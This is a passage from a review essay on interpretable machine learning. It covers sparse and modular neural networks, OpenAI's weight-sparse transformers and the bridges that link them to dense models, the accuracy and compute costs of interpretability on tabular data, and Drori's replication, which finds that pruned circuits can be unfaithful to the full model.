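One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples of its activity and found much more unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but he thought the effect was too large to come from bias. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others, and that someone who looked only at the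 readable ones could wrongly think they had seen everything. They later added that a neuron's strongest activations are probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons have single meanings.

### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, acted on the connections between neurons instead. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, assigns every neuron a position on a plane and adds a penalty to the loss:

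loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (length of connection × size of its weight)

A weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.0 over a distance of 2 but 0.1 over a distance of 0.2, before multiplying by λ. Biases add a similar penalty. Training therefore removes weak connections and brings neurons that work together closer. Gradual adjustment can get stuck with a useful neuron in the wrong place, so every few hundred steps the program also tries swapping the most important neurons with others in the same layer. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so a swap shortens the connections without changing the network's outputs.

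The resulting networks are simple enough to draw. One that had to compute two unrelated formulas split into two halves, one for each. Another, trained on modular addition, formed three modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but a majority vote would usually survive the loss of one voter.

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Errors on two of the three formula datasets rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low levels. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours.

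### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI applied a stricter limit to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Most of the models have eight layers and learned from Python code written by other language models. Training works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary network in which any weight can be nonzero.
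2. After each update, keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the number kept, step by step, over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 survives, so a matrix with four million entries keeps about four thousand.
4. At each point where the network computes activations, keep the largest quarter and set the others to zero.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to rank among those kept. The procedure is a constraint in the sense used earlier, with the number of nonzero weights as K. The team measured interpretability by how much of the network each of 20 small Python tasks requires, not by the number of nonzero weights.

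In every task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The team gave each node an on-off mask. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. The team then trained the masks, with the model's weights frozen, to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. They held each switched-off node at its average activation.

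The search was for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, where an edge is a nonzero weight between remaining nodes. Using the geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score.

Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting only the circuit badly damaged it. Some of the size difference arises because the score counts edges. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, and could have far fewer in a sparse one even if the neurons were no easier to interpret. Someone tracing the sparse circuit would still have fewer connections to follow, but that doesn't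 show that its nodes have meanings.

### Two circuits in detail

To answer this question, the team chose tasks that looked simple and interpreted three circuits by hand. Each circuit took a researcher about a day.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning across all the training data.

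The second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over the text so far. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and the model outputs two brackets if the average exceeds it.

Averaging is a flawed way to count open brackets. Suppose the model closes two brackets only when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.20, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found it in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

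The explanation predicted failures on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, which is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. But the description leaves out many weaker contributions. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts add 1,217 more. The team doubts that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

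For the third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, the explanation is only partial. The model seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and later use the name to look up the type.

The team also acknowledges that freezing unused nodes at their average is a weaker test of faithfulness than replacing them with values from other real inputs. In a 2026 replication, Drori found that such circuits may be unfaithful.

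### Capability, size and computing

For a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but worsens the pretraining loss. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss, so widening the network improves the whole Pareto front. Training can select from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones.

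*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team also tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a simple on-off switch, which would make it easier to explain. This was generally easier in models with more nonzero weights, whereas a developer who wanted small circuits would choose fewer.

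The greatest practical obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in those circuits and about 60 trillion outside them. Other causes, such as the many neurons that stop responding to anything during training, may be easier to fix. The team thinks some improvement is feasible but doesn't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

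A second obstacle is that the team has struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping models interpretable. Gao still hopes to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Such a model might contain patterns that researchers could look for in larger models. The team has some indirect evidence for this hope, since sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly.

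### Bridges to dense models

The team also addresses this drawback by using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two with small modules called bridges, placed before each attention step and each block of neurons. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

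Training rewards the bridges for translating accurately between the dense and sparse models. It also runs mixtures of the two, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and a bridge passes the result to the other model to finish. These mixtures are trained to produce output close to the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to do similar work to the dense model at similar stages, rather than reaching the same outputs in a different way.

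The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, and the effect was weaker but in the right direction.

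These are two hand-picked channels in a very small model, so they show only that a sparse model's variables can sometimes control a dense one. The sparse model is also still expensive to train, even with a bridge. The team suggests reducing this expense by covering only a narrow, important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests.

### Explaining single weights

Knowing what a weight does in one task doesn't tell us what it does in others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short programs, for where the weight matters.

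A good rule has to pass two checks. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the rule recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead recovers only 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, and a weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75. The second check and a ban on rules that apply to more than half of all positions exclude rules that pass the first check by covering nearly everything.

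Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then applied each rule to text that had not been used to write it. The stricter test in the last column requires a reliably high average over ten such samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
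| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and a training text. In that comparison, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold on the stricter test. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports a share of 17–35% for sparse models, which matches the results of the easier test.

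The individual results can be very clear. One weight in OpenAI's model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". One neuron seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have more specific functions, with separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the model's parameters have explanations, but this includes the zeros, which make up about 99% of the parameters and have nothing to explain. The true share of understandable weights could be higher than the test shows, because the rules are based only on nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". On the other hand, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

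### Limiting active neurons or attention links

Several groups have looked for kinds of sparsity that require less computation. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. In each layer of the main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons pass on a signal for any token. In the neuron-description test explained earlier, a language model's predictions of whether a neuron would be active were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

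That dense model had an eighth as many neurons, so the readable model needed much more width to match it. Within the tested range, lowering the limit on active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to hold the loss constant. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, which directly demonstrates superposition. The models have five layers and were trained on children's stories. Their circuits have a median of 12 neurons and each explain a single prediction, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's circuits for whole tasks.

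Attention can be made sparse after ordinary training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a switch on every link through which an attention head can pass information between two tokens. They then minimised the number of open links while holding the loss near its original value. This applies the earlier tolerance rule to training, with the program automatically adjusting the penalty on open links. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44% while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

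When GPT-2 copied a string of letters, 9 attention heads explained 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 before fine-tuning. Across the tasks and both models, circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer links. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as this approach's main limitation, but for anyone who already has such a model, fine-tuning it is surely better than training a new one. A more serious limitation is that the method leaves the neurons between the attention steps as polysemantic as before.

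It may be possible to get sparse connections without retraining. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two connects a few inputs to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off and trace its effects. The method reached the same fidelity as rival methods with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. However, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model they tested. They replaced every attention and neuron matrix only in GPT-2, and that required some fine-tuning. If the method works on whole large models, it would weaken the case for training sparse ones.

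### Experts with separate outputs

Many large language models already use a form of sparsity called a mixture of experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Developers adopted the design to reduce computation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router selects a smaller share of the experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency in toy models with artificial data, at a similar loss.

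Some researchers have redesigned the experts to make them easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which also limits activity inside each expert and favours experts with few active neurons. It predicts text better than GPT-2. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its nonlinearity, so the layer's calculation is linear once the router has chosen the experts. With equal compute, this design predicted text better than standard dense layers. In a small four-layer model trained on stories, similar words such as names and pronouns activated similar sets of neurons. The interpretability study used this small model, while the performance tests used models with up to four billion parameters.

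Experts' contributions can still become hard to tell apart when the model adds up their outputs. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) prevents this within each layer. The router selects 38 of 768 experts, and each expert writes one number to a position that no other expert can use. A similar description test measures readability, but a description scores only by fitting new passages better than descriptions of other positions do.

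| Model | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Experts with separate outputs | 2.417 | 0.523 |

All three models used nearly the same amount of computation per token. The new design outperformed the dense model on both measures. It also scored slightly higher than the 0.489 reached by a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs.

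The standard mixture was the least readable in this test, which examined the sum of the experts' outputs. Herbst and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this result, examined neurons inside the experts. The standard mixture also had by far the lowest loss, giving the correct tokens about 22% more probability on average than the readable design did. Developers who choose the readable design over a dense model therefore gain readability without losing accuracy, but those who already use experts lose considerable accuracy by switching to it.

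## What interpretability costs in accuracy, computing and labour

The cost of an interpretable model depends on what it replaces, as with the mixture of experts with separate outputs. People also tend to confuse three claims about cost:

- A constraint cannot lower the best achievable training loss.
- A constraint can raise or lower the error on new data.
- A training method may fail to find the best model that meets the constraint.

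The claim about training loss holds for any constraint, because an unconstrained search could also have chosen the best constrained model. It matters little in practice, since nobody needs predictions for the training examples. The other two claims depend on the data and the algorithm. They are easy to confuse, and Breiman may have confused them when he compared single trees with forests.

### When a constraint improves accuracy

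Suppose a company predicts delivery times from two depots. The true averages are 50 and 52 minutes, and the variance of delivery times around each average is 36. A decision tree with two leaves predicts each depot's average from the training data, while a tree with one leaf predicts the overall average from the same data for both depots. The table gives each tree's expected squared error.

| Training deliveries per depot | Training error, one leaf | Training error, two leaves | New-data error, one leaf | New-data error, two leaves |
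|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 35 | 32 | 39 | 40 |
| 18 | 36 | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| 36 | 36.5 | 35 | 37.5 | 37 |

The two-leaf tree always fits the training data better, but with nine deliveries per depot it predicts new deliveries less accurately. The one-leaf tree predicts one minute too high for one depot and one minute too low for the other, and this bias adds 1 to its error. But it averages 18 deliveries instead of 9, so chance variation in the average adds 36/18 = 2, compared with 36/9 = 4 for the two-leaf tree. When the data is noisier, the simpler tree remains more accurate up to a larger sample size. With a variance of 144, the two trees would be equally accurate at 72 deliveries per depot instead of 18.

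Dziugaite and colleagues analyse the same balance for yes-or-no classifiers. They divide the error on new data into approximation error, the lowest error any model in the class can reach, and estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. A constraint can raise approximation error but never lower it, so accuracy improves only if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

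How far estimation error can fall depends on the amount of data. Ignoring constants, the error is at most about √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the model class. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a constraint reduces C from 1,000 to 10. With 1,000 examples, the bound falls from 1 to 0.1, so the constraint could improve accuracy a great deal. With a million examples, the bound falls only from 0.032 to 0.003, so a constraint that raised approximation error by five percentage points would almost certainly reduce accuracy.

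The constraint may not reduce overfitting if the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, because the larger class's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/m. With a million examples, that is 0.001, compared with 0.003 for the constrained class. This gives some independent support to Rudin's distinction between noisy tabular data and photographs, on which large networks can come close to perfect accuracy.

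The theory's guarantees apply only if the judgement of which models are interpretable doesn't depend on the training data. They don't apply when doctors read a model's curves and reject the ones that look odd, because the training data shaped those curves.

### The price of interpretability as a curve

Models can be more or less interpretable, and a single figure for the accuracy lost obscures this. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) define the "price" as a curve, the Pareto front between error and interpretability. The curve depends on how interpretability is measured, and their measure reflects how people read a model, one piece at a time.

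They build a linear model in steps, each of which changes one coefficient. The interpretability loss adds up the errors of all the models along the way:

γ × error after step 1 + γ² × error after step 2 + …

A large γ (gamma) favours models that need few steps, which amounts to counting coefficients, while a small γ favours models whose early steps are accurate.

Their small example predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight. The most accurate model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with an error of 0.25. A reader who sees the height term first starts with a rough but sensible model, with an error of 1.13. A reader who sees the weight term first starts with a model in which heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than the 2.04 of a model with no terms. Counting coefficients can't distinguish these two readings, since both lead to the same formula.

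Choosing the best first step and then the best second step gives errors of 0.42 and 0.39. With γ = 1 the total is 0.81, compared with 1.38 for the most accurate model, so this pair of steps is more interpretable by this measure. However, its final error is 0.39 rather than 0.25. Someone who only counts coefficients would see no gain in interpretability to justify the higher error.

On real data, the loss of accuracy was much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues predicted average test scores at Californian schools from ten features per school, starting with a model that used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Four changes to its coefficients reduced the error from 0.122 to 0.097, and the best linear model with all the features reached 0.095. Because the scores have a variance of 1, the shorter model explains 90.3% of the variation and the full one 90.5%. These errors were measured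 on the data used for fitting, so they concern the claim about training loss. On new schools, the six unused features might improve predictions even less.

### Readable models against black boxes

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from benchmarks that train many kinds of model on the same data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned every model, completed 68,500 runs and inspected the plots that the models produced. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

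A strict trade-off would mean that more interpretability always lowers accuracy, so a few datasets on which a GAM does as well as the best black box are enough to refute it. Suppose boosted trees beat the best GAM by one point on 15 of the 20 datasets and tied with it on the other five. There would be no strict trade-off, but someone who always chose the GAM would still lose 0.75 points on average. A practitioner deciding whether to give up boosted trees needs to know the size of the gap on data like their own, which the conclusion does not provide.

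An earlier study by much the same team compared five GAM variants with six traditional models and also found no strict trade-off, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Five of the six researchers worked on both studies, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. Other groups' work provides better support, such as the FICO loan comparison and the pneumonia model, where readable additive models did about as well as black boxes.

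### Rankings among interpretable methods

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They describe it as a test of sixteen interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification. Four methods appear in both groups, so there are twelve distinct methods.

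The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it can't show what a practitioner gives up by using an interpretable method instead of a random forest or a neural network, only what they give up by choosing one interpretable method over another. Billa and colleagues still conclude that modern interpretable methods can be competitive in accuracy.

In regression, the loss of accuracy is substantial. Explainable boosting machines ranked first. The next group included symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN (a GAM whose curves come from neural networks) and polynomial regression. Plain linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. The order changed fairly predictably with the data. For example, linear models did worse when the true relationship was curved, and all the methods performed similarly when one feature closely tracked the outcome.

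Simpler models were not always less accurate. Raw scores did not differ significantly between symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines, or between ordinary linear regression and LASSO, a version of linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

Symbolic regression also behaved much as the theory predicts, doing very well on small datasets but losing ground to other methods on large ones. More training time did not help, and its formulas stayed small however much data it had. Billa and colleagues think its preference for short formulas stopped it from capturing finer patterns. Such a limit can therefore help with a few hundred cases but reduce accuracy with many thousands.

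Classification had no such hierarchy. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other five methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues trained a further model to predict how hard each dataset would be from properties such as its size and the overlap between classes. It explained 64% of the variation in difficulty for regression but only 28% for classification. They also could not reliably predict which of two classifiers would be more accurate, so they advise practitioners to train several and compare them. Because there was no clear ranking, someone who needs a particular form, such as a tree, may lose little accuracy by choosing it.

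The researchers then tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. For regression, they trained on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested on the remaining quarter. The ranking of methods stayed largely the same, but polynomial regression and decision trees dropped, while LASSO held up better. A drop is expected for trees, because each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes and so can't predict a value outside their range. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings still overlapped.

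These shifts change how common each outcome is, but they don't reproduce a failure like the pneumonia model's. A benchmark without doctors also can't measure how often a readable model would help someone anticipate such a failure.

### Evidence for a trade-off

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, did find a trade-off. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They generally fitted three versions of each type of model: one with few parameters, one with many and one tuned by cross-validation. They ranked all the models for interpretability, first by type on a published scale and then by number of parameters.

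Among the intrinsically interpretable models, the more interpretable ones predicted significantly worse. This agrees with the regression ranking of Billa and colleagues, in which flexible additive models outperformed plain linear ones. There was no such relationship between interpretability and accuracy among the black boxes.

But a correlation across models doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a good interpretable one. Suppose readable models with 2, 8 and 20 parameters have errors of 300, 200 and 150 bicycles in the daily count, and a black box has an error of 150. Among the readable models, each gain in interpretability reduces accuracy, yet a planner who picks the one with 20 parameters gets the same accuracy as with the black box. Including very small models makes a negative correlation more likely, because some of them will be too simple for the data. Obster and colleagues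 restrict their conclusion to this kind of structured data, and they recommend the more interpretable model when performance is comparable.

Their ranking also assumes that types of model form an ordered scale of interpretability. Dziugaite and colleagues reproduce a well-known slide from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that makes the same assumption and suggests an inherent trade-off between explainability and performance. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reports a user study that tested this assumption with five common algorithms and four datasets. According to *Research paper published in IJIM*, an announcement from the University of Magdeburg, the algorithms fell into three groups by explainability, with somewhat different performance, rather than along a continuous trade-off. The researchers also warn that an algorithm's theoretical interpretability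 does not guarantee that end users will find it explainable.

If users see only three groups of algorithms, switching to a supposedly more interpretable algorithm in the same group may reduce accuracy without making the model clearer to them. Switching to a more interpretable group may be worth the lost accuracy. However, user ratings are weak evidence of understanding, because people can feel they understand a model and still fail to predict its output.

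### Computing

An interpretability requirement can make training harder even when it costs no accuracy in principle. Dziugaite and colleagues give an extreme example, using rules made of three alternatives. A bank might approve a loan if the applicant

- is employed and has no debts, or
- owns a home and is over 40, or
- has a guarantor and has never been bankrupt.

This rule is easy to read. But unless RP = NP, no algorithm can reliably learn such rules and write them in this form in time that grows only polynomially with the number of facts about each applicant. Most complexity theorists consider RP = NP very unlikely.

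The problem becomes easy if the rule can be written in another form. Picking one condition from each alternative gives a clause such as "employed, or owns a home, or has a guarantor". The original rule is equivalent to requiring all eight such clauses. A program can start with every possible clause and delete any that is false for an applicant the bank should approve. Thirty yes-or-no facts give 60 possible conditions and 60³ = 216,000 clauses, which a computer can check quickly.

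The surviving list may be far too long to read, and it may also need more data. The number of training examples needed for a guarantee grows roughly with 3n for the readable form and with n³ for the long one, where n is the number of facts. For n = 30, these are 90 and 27,000. The readable form therefore needs less data, but it needs much more computing. This is a worst-case result, and real datasets are often easier.

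Much of the extra computing goes into proving that a model is the best possible. Bertsimas and colleagues looked for the best ten-step linear model on a dataset with 100 rows and six features. An exact solver took about 5 seconds. A search that repeatedly improved two steps at a time found the same solution in 0.019 seconds, but it could not show that the solution was optimal.

Billa and colleagues found a similar gap in the time needed to grow trees, with GOSDT taking about 100 times as long as the ordinary greedy method. The extra time produced much smaller trees, but they were slightly less accurate on the whole. In the earlier Monk 2 example, however, GOSDT's tree was both smaller and more accurate.

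They call this extra time an "interpretability tax", but the term also covers time that isn't spent on making models interpretable. Explainable boosting machines and IGANN are slower than linear regression because they fit flexible curves, which would take time whether or not anyone wanted to read them. Some interpretable methods are also fast. LASSO produces sparse models and was among the fastest methods. Its penalty, the sum of the absolute coefficients, is much easier to optimise than a count of leaves.

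The absolute amount of computing is modest for tabular data. The benchmark allowed each final model at most five minutes on one processor core, and each round of tuning at most 100 minutes. That would matter little to a hospital that retrains a model once a month. The same ratio is impractical for a large language model, and this is the main obstacle for the sparse transformers described earlier.

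### Labour, and the costs side by side

Concept bottlenecks need people, or another model, to label the training data. If a radiologist takes 10 seconds to judge each of 10 concepts on 10,000 X-rays, labelling takes about 280 hours. Using language models as labellers, as Guide Labs did for Steerling-8B, replaces most of this labour with computing. Tabular data rarely needs concept labels because its columns usually have names already, though the names may mean little to the user.

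The table sets these costs beside the others, using results from this and earlier sections. A dash means that these studies give no figure.

| Cost | Tabular data | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Little or none for good GAMs on some datasets (Kruschel and colleagues); more for plain linear models in regression (Billa and colleagues) | 0.5 points on handwritten digits, for a small network with short connections (Liu and colleagues) | About 6 benchmark points for Steerling-8B, compared with models trained on different data |
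| Training compute | About 100 times for GOSDT compared with greedy trees, but minutes in total | – | 100 to 1,000 times for sparse transformers |
| Concept labels | Usually none | 50 marked images in one artificial task (Ross and colleagues) | 44 million passages tagged by a language model, which a smaller model then learned from |
| Expert time | Repeated rounds of review, not timed (Rudin and colleagues) | – | About a day for each circuit in a small model |

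The evidence that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy comes almost entirely from tabular data, where many models predict well and some of them are simple. Most of the evidence that a constraint can improve accuracy, including the concrete-strength experiments, also comes from tabular data. For text, Guide Labs argues that the penalty from its concept module stays fixed as models grow, but the results from its small models don't settle this. Anyone who cites the tabular results to support an interpretable language model is therefore relying on evidence about a different kind of problem.

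Expert time is the hardest cost to compare, because post-hoc explanation requires it too. A bank that uses a black box has to check that its explanations are stable and faithful, and repeat this whenever it replaces the model, while one that uses a GAM has to pay someone to review the curve for every feature and decide which curves to correct. Rudin expects the interpretable model to take more expert time to build, but which approach costs more over several years probably depends on how often the bank retrains its model and how many decisions its customers challenge.

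## Whether optimising a measure of interpretability makes it misleading

Selecting or training a model for interpretability is worthwhile only if people end up understanding the model better. The second question dividing the five positions is whether a measure of interpretability still tracks understanding once practitioners have used it to choose or train a model. It may not, because picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates how interpretable the chosen model is, and training on a score can raise it without making the model easier to understand.

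### Picking the highest score

Suppose a model's measured score is its true interpretability plus noise, such as the luck of which eight crowdworkers took the test. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected true value = measured score × V ÷ (V + N)

where V is the variance of true interpretability and N is the variance of the noise. When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a measured score of 2 implies an expected true value of 1. A fresh test of the same model would also give 1 on average.

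The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. If the true values and the noise both have variance 1, the best-scoring of ten models has an average measured score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best of a hundred, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8, so the wider search still finds a better model on average. Averaging four independent tests of each model would reduce the noise variance to a quarter, and a model with a score of 2 would then have an expected true value of 1.6 rather than 1.

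A high score overstates true interpretability more when the two are weakly correlated, because the fraction V ÷ (V + N) equals the square of their correlation. If that correlation were 0.48, the top of the range Hoyle and colleagues found between topic coherence and human scores, a score of 2 would imply a true interpretability of only about 0.5.

### Training on the score

Suppose a decision tree predicts a complication only if a patient is over 65, smokes and has high blood pressure. With one condition per question, the tree needs four leaves. If the software allows it, a program that minimises leaves will combine all three conditions into one question. The tree then needs only two leaves, but a nurse still has to check all three conditions.

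Repeating the measurement would not reveal this problem, because the tree does have two leaves. The fault is in the definition of the measure, so more data or more crowdworkers would reduce noise but not fix it. Concept leakage arises similarly, when an optimiser improves predictions by storing extra information in a named concept.

Optimising a measure of interpretability does not always make it misleading. When Plumb and colleagues trained networks for explanation fidelity, people needed fewer steps to reach a target prediction. Fidelity closely matched the task, and a trick that raised the score may have been harder to find than a real improvement. The risk is greatest when a program can search a huge number of possibilities and the measure captures only part of what people want, as in the search for circuits.

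### Drori's replication

In February 2026 Drori published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of the OpenAI team's work on sparse language models. He trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories. He then pruned them on three tasks:

- Complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Complete "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", where the right pronoun refers to the first name.
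- Decide whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, and Drori could explain roughly how each one worked. So far, these results mostly agree with the original study.

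He then changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. "Is" is not a sensible continuation of "when leo went to the woods,", yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the changed task with over 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model does not perform.

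Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head averaged over every word equally. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names, but it doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes also changed their roles. One was active on female names in the pruned model but on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict the sentence type.

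The most practical failure concerned new inputs. In the "him or her" task, Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, matching the gender of the first name gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first-name rule gives "him" and the second-name rule gives "her".

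The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed-gender sentences and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it cannot have been relying on the second-name rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. A researcher who ran the pruning only once could easily have published a small, clear circuit that misrepresented the model.

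### Why pruning can find circuits that the model does not use

One explanation is that nodes cancel each other out. Suppose four nodes respond to male names and add 3, 2, −3 and −2 to the score for "is". These sum to zero, so the full model has no tendency to write "is". Pruning can keep the first two nodes and switch off the others, and the resulting circuit gives "is" a score of 5. The circuit's nodes all come from the full model, but it favours "is" only because pruning removed the nodes that cancelled the effect.

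Drori found another shortcut in LayerNorm, the rescaling step described earlier. Suppose the nodes that favour the right answer contribute 10 to a signal of size 20. If pruning keeps only a few of those nodes, which contribute 1, and shrinks the signal to 2, the right answer's relative strength after rescaling is still 0.5. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. They also did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this shortcut does not explain the whole problem.

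Drori cautioned that his results show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. With a better method, sparse models might still prove to have smaller circuits. He also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team held them at their average values. He suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. He had chosen zero early on because it gave smaller circuits at a given loss, which means his own choice of method was also optimising circuit size.

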